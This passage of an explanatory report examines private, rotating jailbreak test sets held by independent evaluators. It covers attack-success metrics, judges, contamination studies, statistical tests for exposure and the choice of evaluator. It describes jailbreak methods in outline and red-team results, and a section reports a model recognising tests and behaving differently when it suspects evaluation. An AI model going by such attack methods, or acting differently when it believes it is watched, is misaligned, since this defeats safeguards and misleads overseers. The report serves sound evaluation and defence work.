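# Private and rotating jailbreak test sets held by independent evaluators

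## Jailbreak tests and the proposal to keep them secret

A private jailbreak test set is a collection of prompts, kept secret from an AI system's developer, that an independent evaluator uses to measure how well the system resists misuse. In the fullest version of the proposal, the evaluator also rotates the set, retiring prompts after use and adding new ones. School examinations have long worked this way. The proposal addresses a weakness of published tests, whose scores mean less once developers can prepare for the exact prompts.

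### How a test run becomes a score

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Many developers also add filters that scan users' prompts and the model's replies. Refusal training and filters are both safeguards, or measures against misuse. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the system produce content that its safeguards would normally block, for example by presenting the request as role-play or encoding it.

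Evaluators usually build such prompts in two stages. They write a seed prompt, which makes the harmful request plainly, and then use a jailbreak technique to disguise it as an attack prompt. A fixed collection of attack prompts is called an attack set. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) describe one such set, made for the industry consortium MLCommons, in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. It has 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, and twelve techniques, one of which they dropped from the results because they could not score it with their method. They sent every seed to each tested system both plain and disguised, so that they could tell whether the jailbreak had caused a bad answer or the system would have given one anyway. Across eight systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% under attack.

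A jailbreak test can be run on a bare model or on a model with its filters switched on. The two can score quite differently, so a score applies only to the configuration tested.

Somebody also has to decide whether a response is in violation, meaning that it breaks the test's written rules on harmful content. That person or model is the judge. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the judge inside the definition of jailbreaking itself. For a harmful goal G, the attacker's task is to find a prompt P such that

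JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where LLM(P) is the model's response to P. On this definition a different judge can turn a failed attack into a successful one without a single word of the response changing.

In an invented example, an evaluator applies each of five techniques to 20 seed prompts, which gives 100 attack prompts. When the evaluator sends the seeds unmodified, one of the 20 gets a violating response, a rate of 5%. The model clearly refuses 70 of the 100 attack prompts. The judge reads the other 30 responses and finds that 12 are harmless (vague, off-topic or garbled) and 18 are in violation. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that get a response judged to be in violation, which here is 18%. The techniques therefore raised the violation rate by 13 percentage points.

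The same 100 responses could have produced other headlines. A crude judge that counts every response without a refusal phrase would report 30%. And if the 18 successes fall on nine of the 20 seeds, then 45% of the harmful requests got through by at least one route. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common formula that counts by request in this way:

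$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

Here n is the number of harmful requests, y<sub>it</sub> is the response to request q<sub>i</sub> on attempt t, K<sub>i</sub> is the number of attempts made on that request, and J is the judge's verdict. A request counts as a success if any attempt on it works, so more attempts raise the rate. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts works is about 60%.

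The choice of judge can matter even more than the counting. When Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into a less widely spoken language, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases. A language model applying a stricter standard counted four. One of the tested models had often just translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but would not help a criminal. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) concludes more generally that apparent progress from one study to the next can depend substantially on the judge.

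The attacks in any fixed set, secret or not, are static, meaning that the evaluator chooses them in advance. A determined attacker uses adaptive attacks, revising the prompt in response to how the system behaves. Chao and colleagues point out that attacks carried over from undefended models give only a lower bound on the worst case. A low attack success rate on a fixed set therefore means that the system withstood most of those prompts, but a patient attacker may still do better.

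### Why a published set wears out

A good reported score brings a developer attention and investment, and a bad grade on a safety test can drive both away. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game in which the evaluator first fixes the test and the developer then decides where to direct its effort. If the developer can read every prompt, the easiest way to raise its score may be to address those prompts without fixing the general weakness. Most of the economic models they review favour some secrecy or randomness to discourage gaming, though they acknowledge that openness can work better when developers respond to a known test by making real improvements.

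The obvious way to exploit a published test set is to train on it, though developers may do so in good faith. Chao and colleagues publish their attack prompts so that other researchers can reproduce results. They also suggest the prompts as a starting dataset for adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. This may well make the model safer, but reporting a score on the same prompts afterwards is a problem.

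In the invented example, suppose the evaluator publishes its 100 prompts and the developer trains the model until it refuses them all. The reported attack success rate falls from 18% to zero. The evaluator then writes 100 new prompts using the same five techniques, and 15 of them work, so the safeguards have improved by about three percentage points even though the public score improved by 18.

A developer can also put a filter in front of an unchanged model to recognise the published prompts or their typical phrasing. Maple and colleagues warn that a system may learn to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Three of their eight systems gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to plain ones. These systems may have refused prompts because they looked like jailbreaks, but the result could also reflect genuine robustness, failure to understand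 the disguised requests or errors by the judge. Publishing the judge creates a similar risk. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, the paper on MLCommons's general safety benchmark, keep the exact models in their automated judge confidential, because a developer could install the same judge as a filter and earn a perfect score with a system that is not perfectly safe.

Published test prompts can also end up in training data by accident, because developers train models on enormous quantities of web text. Contamination is the presence of test prompts, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. Some test authors put a marker, called a "canary string", in their published data to help detect it. Even so, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry, notes that it is hard to keep anything public out of training data. The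 post concludes that holding back a small portion of a test set would not reduce the risk by much, because developers can also use the released portion to generate similar training examples.

The effect of accidental contamination is less clear for a jailbreak score than for an ordinary exam score. A model that has seen a mathematics question together with its answer can repeat the answer. An attack prompt has no correct answer to memorise, and a web page that reproduces a successful jailbreak may also include the harmful reply (the public JailbreakBench archive stores the two together). Training on such a page might make a model more compliant. Accidental contamination could therefore make a model look either safer or less safe, whereas deliberate training and filtering make it look safer.

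Secrecy is the natural remedy, and at least one systematic review of benchmarks supports it. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scored 26 AI benchmarks against a list of known ways benchmarks fail. It concludes that every short-lived benchmark among them would last substantially longer if its practices were more confidential. This is more a reasoned judgement than a measurement, because the review found too few long-lived benchmarks to check its longevity scores against how results changed over time.

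### The proposal

Under the proposal, an outside body, such as a government institute or an independent organisation, runs the jailbreak tests instead of the developer. It keeps the prompts secret, replaces them from time to time, and publishes the scores.

Each part of the proposal addresses a problem that the others don't. Keeping the prompts secret stops a developer from training on their wording or filtering for it. An outside evaluator needs to hold them because a developer with its own secret set could tune the model against it and would have a stake in the result. ISED says that holding back data and testing systems on it is a role "well-suited to impartial third-party entities", and includes among these the international network of government AI institutes to which the post's authors belong. Publishing the results helps customers and regulators, who would otherwise have only the developer's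 account.

Replacing the prompts in a private test set addresses two problems. The first is exposure, which accumulates each time a prompt reaches a party that could store it or train on it. The second is that jailbreak techniques age. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates in the papers their attacks came from. They suggest as one reason that some attacks are several years old and that the models of the time may have been easier to break. Even a set that never leaked could therefore end up measuring resistance to outdated attacks.

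Rotation is the planned replacement of used prompts with new ones. An evaluator that rotates a set will probably want a reserve set of private prompts that it has never sent to any model. It will probably also want some anchor prompts, which it keeps across two versions of the set so that it can compare their scores.

The proposal would keep the prompts secret, and perhaps parts of the scoring machinery, but the method can be public. Truong and colleagues would hide a benchmark's content (its questions, answer keys and scoring rules) and publish its design, which explains what the test measures and gives the evidence that it does so. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes almost the same distinction between disclosing test items, which makes a test less useful over time, and disclosing procedures, which makes the evaluator accountable.

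### Four ways to arrange a test

JailbreakBench is the clearest example of a fully public jailbreak test. Chao and colleagues released its 100 harmful requests along with attack prompts, model responses and scoring code, so anyone can rerun the test.

An evaluator can publish part of a test set for developers to practise on and score them on hidden prompts. AILuminate works this way, with practice and official sets that MLCommons designed to be statistically equivalent. The practice set shows developers roughly what to expect, and *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that they can still over-optimise for the specific task, even if they never see the hidden items.

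A fully private set has no public portion. Truong and colleagues give the example of SEAL, a set of leaderboards that Scale AI runs on undisclosed datasets. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is close to fully private. Its attack prompts are secret, but Maple and colleagues drew the seed prompts from AILuminate's public practice set and intend to switch to the confidential official set later. A private set doesn't necessarily rotate, and an evaluator could use the same secret prompts for years.

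The full proposal calls for test sets that are private and whose questions are replaced on a schedule. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed outline of this arrangement, in its design for PeerBench, a platform for AI tests in general. At each round of testing, the organisers retire a fixed fraction of the questions and replace them. They may release retired questions for research, but those questions never count towards a new score. The plan would need some adjustment for jailbreaks, because a retired attack prompt may still work on somebody's system and could be harmful to release.

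This last arrangement can't rule out contamination, because testing a system means sending it prompts, which its developer may then receive. Enthusiasts sometimes overstate the protection. A notice for a 2026 event at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, says that contamination becomes "impossible by design" when benchmarks are never released and the organisers continuously refresh them. That is true only of prompts that no developer has received.

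### The price of secrecy

Keeping test items private makes results harder to reproduce. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual language test with private items, accepts this drawback. Independent researchers cannot rerun the exact items to replicate a score, so they have to rely on the published method, some illustrative examples and evidence from human checks.

Readers must also trust the evaluator, because outsiders have little way to tell whether the prompts are badly chosen or favour one developer's system. Wohnig and colleagues want secret test items themselves, but they complain that a private benchmark leaves its curator in sole control of access, updates and scoring.

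Each query to a closed model may also reveal the prompts. A closed model's weights, the numbers produced by training, stay on the developer's own computers, so the evaluator has to send the prompts there. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) notes that they arrive in plain text. The developer's server can then log every word. Google DeepMind (2026) says that in high-stakes outside testing, traditionally either the evaluator hands over its prompts or the developer hands over its weights. Maple and colleagues avoided that choice in their first full release by testing only models with public weights, partly to control what happened to the prompts, and left closed systems for later versions.

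## Finding out whether public sets mislead

Keeping prompts secret is worth those drawbacks only if publishing them distorts the scores. Most of the careful evidence on this comes from capability tests, which measure skills such as mathematics. Far fewer researchers have studied this question for jailbreak prompts, and their results are harder to interpret.

### Planting a test in the training data

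Researchers can study the effects of exposure by deliberately training models on test problems. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) used MATH, a public test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. They trained small language models on web text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of the test, including solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies, so that they could trace differences in score to the amount of exposure.

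Models that had seen ten or fewer copies of the test did about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The researchers then reworded the problems and, separately, kept the wording but changed the numbers. Scores fell back almost to zero both times, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics.

By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest's. A test that enters a commercial model's training data by accident will usually make up a far smaller share. But a developer who deliberately trains on a public attack set in a short final stage could easily reach similar concentrations.

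An unchanged score doesn't rule out exposure, either. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured how much probability their models gave to the reference solutions. On this measure, a single copy took almost every model past the best result they projected for clean training with unlimited computing power. That projection is uncertain because it assumes that a fitted trend continues indefinitely. Still, one copy clearly raised the probability of the reference solutions in models whose accuracy had hardly changed.

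Further training on fresh text after the exposure diluted its effect. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes a model's choice of words more random, cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. Long memorised solutions were more easily disrupted than short ones, because the model has to get every word right.

Applying these numbers to jailbreaks would be risky. The largest model had 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the uncontaminated models could solve almost none of the problems, so the contamination had very little ability to build on. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that their experiments can't show how memory and real skill interact in a large model. A refusal is also much shorter than a mathematical solution. A model that has learned to refuse one particular attack prompt has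 only a sentence to get right, so randomness and length would probably do less to expose the memorization.

### Rebuilding a hidden set afterwards

Outsiders can't plant a test in a commercial model's training data, so in 2024 two groups each wrote a new, hidden set to match an old public one and looked for models that did worse on the new one. Their results are for models that developers have long since replaced, but the designs are still useful.

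Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular public test of school mathematics. They then tested whether the new problems were harder, and found that they were not. Annotators asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. Two language models that predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

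The worst models nevertheless scored 8% lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8k text tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it, though this relationship was loose. The scores of the leading models of the time barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues considered whether these models' developers had kept their training data cleaner or whether strong models can solve new problems regardless of whether they have seen the old ones, and leaned towards the second explanation. If they are right, having seen a test does not always inflate a model's score by much.

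Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, gave such a set a name, the "retro-holdout", and a stricter entry exam. They rebuilt one category of TruthfulQA, a public test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Their new questions had to pass four checks:

- models older than TruthfulQA find both sets equally difficult
- the questions in both sets resemble one another in meaning to a similar degree
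- a trained classifier can't tell the sets apart
- people can't tell them apart either

They then tested twenty models, some of which scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public questions. GPT-4 scored 11.1 points higher.

These checks are limited because passing one means only that the researchers found no significant difference. For two of the three older models, the reported margin on the difficulty comparison was seven or eight points, about half of the largest inflation they found. The third model's result was more precise, with a difference of 1.3 points and a margin of 2.8. Differences in difficulty are therefore unlikely to explain the largest gaps, but they might explain some of the smaller ones.

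*ConStat* (2024) turns the same comparison into a statistical test, using reference models to estimate how far apart a model's scores on two benchmarks should be. The second benchmark can be a reworded copy of the first, a set of newly generated questions, or a different public test of the same skill. A drop on reworded questions suggests that the model has memorised phrasing, while a drop only on the different test suggests that its developer has tuned it narrowly to one benchmark. Rewording is a problem for jailbreaks because a disguise can depend on its exact words, so a paraphrase may simply be a weaker attack.

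### Expert scores for longevity

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, the review that favoured confidentiality, scored 26 benchmarks for longevity on a scale from 0 to 100. MLCommons's AILuminate scored highest, at 75. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scored 52, and the public version scored 9. Twenty benchmarks scored 11 or less, including six that scored zero.

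The reviewers assumed that secrecy works when they set these scores, so the scores are not evidence that it does. They listed ways a benchmark can fail, rated the severity of each, and awarded points for countermeasures. One failure, for example, is that developers can run the benchmark as often as they like. The reviewers rated its severity at 0.8 and its starting likelihood at 1. They judged that restricting access cuts the likelihood by 0.7, so a benchmark that does this earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 points and one that doesn't earns nothing. A confidential benchmark is bound to score well under these rules, whether or not its results stay meaningful for longer.

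The judgements are also fairly subjective. When five of the reviewers separately scored one benchmark, they agreed only moderately. The review discloses that at least one of them had also helped to write AILuminate. The scores are most useful as a checklist of things that could go wrong.

### Guardrails on public and new prompts

The most direct comparison for jailbreaks tests guardrail models, which companies use to sort prompts into safe and harmful. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. All nine models in the published comparison were less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

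Some of these gaps come from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, not from jailbreaks. Accuracy here counts both the harmful prompts that the filter blocks and the harmless ones that it lets through. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A lax filter that approves nearly everything will therefore score much higher on the public set, even if it has never seen any of the prompts.

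Young also gives each model's overall accuracy on harmless and on harmful prompts, which is enough for a rough correction. The last column below shows that correction, which is not Young's own. It leaves out the harmless prompts, assuming that each filter was equally accurate on them in both pools.

| Guardrail model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Gap reported by Young (points) | Estimated gap, harmful prompts only (points) |
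|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | about 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | about 46 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | about 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | about 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | about 2 |

After the correction, LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap of 26 points almost disappears. It caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either pool, so its score on the public prompts had little room to fall. The gaps for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain, and they are far too large to be explained by the small number of new prompts, for which Young gives a margin of about eight points.

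Even these two gaps don't show that the filters had trained on the public prompts. Young wrote the new prompts to hide harmful requests in plausible professional settings, such as research or corporate security, whereas many of the public ones ask openly for something harmful. Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. Error rates also varied widely among the public datasets. Averaged over all the models, they were between 9% and 28% on the JailbreakBench categories but 57% on a collection of real jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023. Those jailbreaks were public too, so publication alone doesn't make a prompt easy to catch.

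Young concedes that contamination is unproven and that the gap could come from a difference in the type of prompt. The study does show that a filter's score on well-known prompts can be a very poor predictor of its score on unfamiliar ones. That might matter more to a buyer than the cause, but an evaluator deciding whether secrecy is necessary needs to know the cause. If the new prompts exposed the weakness only because they were harder, equally hard public prompts would have exposed it too.

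### When publication makes a model look worse

Training on a public prompt doesn't necessarily teach a model to refuse it. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View* (Libert and Henselmans, 2026), a study from the Aithos Foundation, reports what looks like the opposite. Libert and Henselmans used a published scenario in which a model plays a stock trader under pressure who gets an illegal inside tip and should refuse to trade on it. They generated 200 variants with the same meaning, in four groups by length, and ran each variant 100 times on each model.

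Llama 3.3 broke the rule in about 85% of runs on the exact published prompt but refused most of the variants. Qwen 3's violation rate rose from near zero to about 30% around the published version. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all of them. If exposure caused the failures, a public test would make Llama 3.3 look much less safe than it is.

The models may have learned from web pages that show the misconduct along with the prompt. Libert and Henselmans don't commit to a cause, though, and their study design can't establish one.

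The study's main problem is that it has only one published prompt, which might have an unusually strong effect. A hundred runs measure a model's behaviour on that prompt quite precisely, but they don't show whether other published prompts have the same effect.

Length is another possible explanation. Violation rates also rose on unpublished variants of about the same length as the original. Qwen 3's jump appeared between the much shorter variants and the slightly shorter ones, so recognising the published wording alone can't explain it. The much shorter variants may leave out the pressure that tempts the model to cheat.

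The study also does not establish that the models had trained on the prompt. Some of the training cut-off dates are community estimates, and the scenario's creators had published their data with a canary string to help developers exclude it. The closest thing to a control is Llama 2, which was released before the scenario. It did no worse on the published prompt than on others of similar length, which is what one would expect if exposure were to blame. But Llama 2 and Llama 3.3 differ in many other ways.

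A stronger study would compare a few dozen published prompts with unpublished variants that match each one in length and detail, running them all on models from before and after the prompts were published. It should include actual jailbreaks, because the trading scenario tests whether a model misbehaves under pressure and contains no disguised harmful request. For now, the Aithos result is a reason to allow for bias in both directions, since an evaluator that expects every private score to be worse than the public one may misread a real result.

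### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently on a public test because it can tell that it is a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, compares the company's Muse Spark model on public and internal evaluations. Meta used a language model to search Muse Spark's written reasoning for any sign that it suspected a test. Such signs appeared in an average of 17.6% of samples on the public evaluations and 1.0% on internal ones that Meta had never publicly discussed. (The report's own summary gives 19.8% and 2.0%.)

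Meta suggests the model may have been trained on discussions of the public tests, but also says the internal scenarios may simply have looked more realistic. The detailed results give some support to the second explanation. Suspicion rates on the public tests ranged from about 7% to 36%, with the two highest on versions of DeceptionBench, which puts the model under pressure to deceive. Someone who had never heard of DeceptionBench might well guess it was a test. Without those two, the public average falls to about 9%. The internal average comes from only three evaluations, including one on flattery, which may look much more like ordinary conversation.

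Keeping test items private didn't stop a model from recognising that it was being tested, either. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran its internal evaluations on Muse Spark. Meta reported that Apollo observed the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model, and Apollo's *Scheming research* page lists the same finding. The model sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning. It had presumably learned about the organisation from public material, which could help it recognise the style of a test whose items it had never seen.

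Recognising a test biases a model's score only if it changes what the model does. Meta compared samples in which Muse Spark voiced suspicion that it was being tested with those in which it didn't. The model did better when suspicious on three evaluations, all public, by a statistically significant margin. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it lacks the information, it correctly abstained in 82% of the suspicious samples and 57% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the questions that look most like tests may also be the easiest. Meta calls the analysis preliminary.

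None of these evaluations measured jailbreak resistance. But an attack prompt can look very much like a test, and if recognizing a test makes a model more careful, its score on an artificial private set will be too high, just as it would be on a public one. The evaluator therefore has to make its prompts realistic as well as secret.

### Separating exposure from difficulty

An evaluator with both a public and a private set can easily mistake the gap in results between them for the effect of exposure. The private prompts may just be harder, which is a problem for Young's comparison. Private prompts are usually newer, and their writers may have had current safeguards in mind.

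The two rebuilt test sets suggest a way to separate the effect of exposure from a difference in difficulty. The evaluator can also test a model that developers finished training before the public set came out. That model can't have trained on the public set, so if it also does worse on the private set, the private set is probably harder. The evaluator can then estimate the effect of exposure by subtracting the older model's gap between the two sets from the gap of the system being tested.

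Here is an invented example in which each set has 1,000 independent prompts:

| | Violations, public set | Violations, private set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested system | 4% | 11% | 7 points |
| Older comparison model | 10% | 15% | 5 points |

The tested system's gap is 7 points, but 5 of those also appear in a model that had no chance to prepare. That leaves 2 points for exposure. In symbols, with p for the violation rate on the public set, q for the rate on the private set, and T and C for the tested system and the comparison model, the estimate is

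$$D = (q_T - p_T) - (q_C - p_C)$$

and its 95% margin of error, for n prompts in each set, is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_T(1-p_T)+q_T(1-q_T)+p_C(1-p_C)+q_C(1-q_C)}{n}}$$

With these numbers the margin is about 3.7 points, so the effect of exposure could plausibly be anything from −1.7 to 5.7 points, a range that includes zero. Without the comparison model, the evaluator would have seen a gap of 7 points with a margin of only 2.3, and might have confidently accused the developer of training on the test.

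The margin is wide because the estimate combines four measured rates, each with its own random error. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 3,400 prompts per set. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points, the evaluator would need nearly 7,000 per set. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt can narrow the margin somewhat, because a prompt that jailbreaks one model will often jailbreak the other, which cancels some of the random error.

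**Shared seeds.** The calculation assumes that every prompt supplies independent information, and real attack sets rarely work like that. Suppose that the 1,000 prompts in each set come from 100 seed prompts, each disguised in ten ways. If a system firmly refuses to discuss one of the underlying requests, all ten versions will probably fail together, and the evaluator has learned much less than ten separate results would have taught it. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

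$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of prompts per seed and ρ is the correlation between results that share a seed. With ten prompts per seed and an invented correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large. The margin grows from 3.7 points to about 6.2, as if each set had only about 360 independent prompts.

The gap between public and private scores can also mislead when both sets use the same seeds. A developer that trained on the public prompts may have taught its model to refuse those particular requests in any disguise. That training then raises the private score too, so the gap understates its effect. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark would have this problem for as long as it uses seeds from AILuminate's public practice set.

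The subtraction also assumes that harder prompts add the same number of percentage points to every model's violation rate, but they might multiply every rate by the same factor instead. The comparison model's rate was 1.5 times as high on the private set as on the public set, and the same multiple would take the tested system from 4% to 6%. Its actual rate was 11%, so under this assumption exposure accounts for 5 points. The tested system's ratio was 2.75, about 1.8 times the comparison model's. The 95% interval for that last figure is 1.2 to 2.8, which excludes 1, the value for equal ratios. The same data therefore give fairly good evidence of exposure when the evaluator compares ratios, but no clear evidence when it subtracts percentage points. The data don't show which scale is right, so the evaluator should choose one before it sees the results and report both.

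The older models used for comparison are usually weaker, which can distort the gap between public and private scores. A model that can't decode a disguised request may give a harmless answer out of confusion, making a set of elaborate new attacks look easier to resist than it is. Haimes and colleagues had a similar problem with TruthfulQA and gave their older models worked examples to bring them up to a usable level. If the techniques in the private set became public after the older model's training but before the tested system's, the newer system may have learned to resist them, and its private score will look better for a reason unrelated to the public set. Using several older models helps, because similar gaps in all of them give the evaluator better grounds for attributing the gap to a difference in difficulty between the sets.

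Even a precise estimate measures only the total effect of publication. Evaluators can't tell from it whether the developer trained on the prompts, added a filter for them or built a model that recognises famous tests. The estimate may still be enough for practical decisions, such as when to retire a prompt.

Anyone building a new set can avoid much of this trouble. Haimes and colleagues suggest that benchmark creators hold back part of the benchmark from the start and regularly compare scores on the two parts. If the evaluator writes a single pool of prompts and randomly chooses which to publish, neither half will be systematically harder and no older model is needed. In the invented example, the gap of 7 points, with its margin of 2.3, would then be a direct estimate of the effect of publication. The evaluator should randomly assign each seed together with all its disguised versions, so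 that no request appears in both halves. The estimate will still be too low if the developer used the published half to train against similar attacks, because some of that training will carry over to the hidden half.

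## Choosing who holds the set

Everyone who uses the scores has to trust whoever keeps the hidden half of the pool. An evaluator may write excellent attacks but be careless with its files, or it may be honest and careful but bound by a contract that lets a developer block a bad result. So it helps to ask separately whether a candidate is competent, impartial, able to keep the prompts safe, and free to publish bad results.

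The main candidates are government institutes, industry consortia, non-profit evaluators and companies. The government institutes include the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. The non-profits include FAR.AI, a research group that tests safeguards, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The consortia include MLCommons, and the companies include Scale AI, which runs the SEAL leaderboards.

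### Competence

FAR.AI's own testing gives unusually direct evidence of how much the attacker's skill matters. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested flagship closed models from four developers, using attacks that combined components from a pool of 67 known ones. A combination counted as "universal" if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of the first 1,000 combinations, chosen at random, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

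A single experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) then assembled 500 combinations by hand from the same components. Of these, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5, up from about 6%, and 46% were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from about 2%. The models and the requests had not changed. A holder with no experienced attackers on its staff could therefore easily give a weak system too high a score.

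The test can separate strong safeguards from weak ones, but it can't rank the two strongest systems, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither method found a universal jailbreak for either one. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks, which might have ranked them, for a later version.

Scoring also takes skill. Five members of FAR.AI's team labelled 600 responses by hand to check the automated judge, whose verdicts matched theirs 89% of the time. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the responses people judged unsuccessful, but it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. FAR.AI hired two outside companies with expertise in weapons and cybersecurity for the more technical half of the harmful requests. A small organisation can hire expertise it lacks, but a government institute can more easily consult weapons scientists with security clearances.

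MLCommons needs less skill at attacking models because it doesn't invent the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark. Maple and colleagues adapted known techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. This is a reasonable way to measure resistance to known attacks, but developers read the same literature, so they can prepare for the techniques even if they never see the prompts.

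### The face recognition precedent

The best-established example of a trusted holder is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that tests commercial face recognition systems on images the vendors never see. Truong and colleagues describe how this works. In the 2006 round, NIST ran every vendor's algorithm on the same hidden data in the same environment. It often keeps its test data secret even after a round has ended. Any vendor may enter, and NIST publishes its protocols, uses standard error measures and issues detailed reports with rankings.

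NIST sells no face recognition products and has published findings unfavorable to the industry. In a 2019 report on demographic differences, it found that many algorithms wrongly matched the faces of Asian and African American people 10 to 100 times as often as those of white people. Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high, even though outsiders have only a limited view of the specific tasks.

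NIST's way of testing face recognition is hard to copy for closed AI models. Vendors submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them itself, so the images stay with NIST. The developer of a closed language model usually keeps the model and makes the evaluator send the prompts. Trask and colleagues say evaluators sometimes get direct access to weights for high-stakes work, but mostly when they have a deep relationship with the developer, for example as its employees. They know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model's weights just to keep a test secret.

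NIST's history therefore supports the case for a neutral government examiner with a long record. It provides much less evidence about whether such an examiner could keep jailbreak prompts away from a company whose servers must process them.

### Government institutes

Taxpayers fund the government institutes, which don't sell chatbots. Their governments could also require access to models by law, an option no other candidate has. So far, though, the British and American institutes have mostly tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements.

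A voluntary agreement gives the developer some leverage, because an institute that publishes an embarrassing result may lose its early access. One way to cope with this is to publish results without naming the models. The UK institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024) reported that all five models tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but did not identify them. A minister could learn something about the state of the industry from these results, but they would not help a company choose a chatbot.

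Developers have less leverage once a model is on sale. Timm and colleagues tested closed models through the developers' own interfaces and published the results by name. An evaluator may still need some cooperation, however. MLCommons (2026) warns that sending thousands of harmful prompts through an ordinary account would trigger a provider's abuse detection. It plans to use "whitelisted channels", in which a provider agrees in advance to accept the test prompts. A government could require providers to accept them by law, and would then not need to stay on good terms with the developer.

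A more serious worry is that an evaluator may be politically directed. In September 2025 CAISI, part of NIST, reported that the most secure model it tested from the Chinese developer DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. The US Commerce Secretary used the announcement to warn against relying on foreign AI.

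A slanted choice of prompts is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the result also suited the government that published it, and an outsider can't tell whether the same figure for an American model would have come out as quickly or at all. The best answer is for the institute to set rules before testing on which systems it will test, when it will publish and who (if anyone) can delay the results. NIST's face recognition reports offer some reassurance that a government laboratory can publish findings unwelcome to companies in its own country.

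The state may also want the attacks for itself, since a collection of working jailbreaks against widely used systems would be useful to an intelligence service. A foreign developer might reasonably wonder who else in the government can read the set. One reply is that intelligence services can write their own jailbreaks and a fixed set of old techniques won't add much to what they have. Another is that private holders face a similar temptation, because they could sell the prompts. Neither reply removes the concern. An institute could reduce it by adopting a written rule barring other agencies from the set and by telling developers about working attacks once it retires the prompts.

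Institutes in different countries can each hold their own set, so no single one has to serve the whole world. In August 2026 the Singapore institute used its own private prompts to test a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for harmful content in a Singaporean context. A British or American evaluator would probably have written a worse set for that purpose. Trask and colleagues describe the test as a pilot of the technology and give no safety scores, so it doesn't show how the institute would respond to a bad score.

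### Evaluators that developers pay

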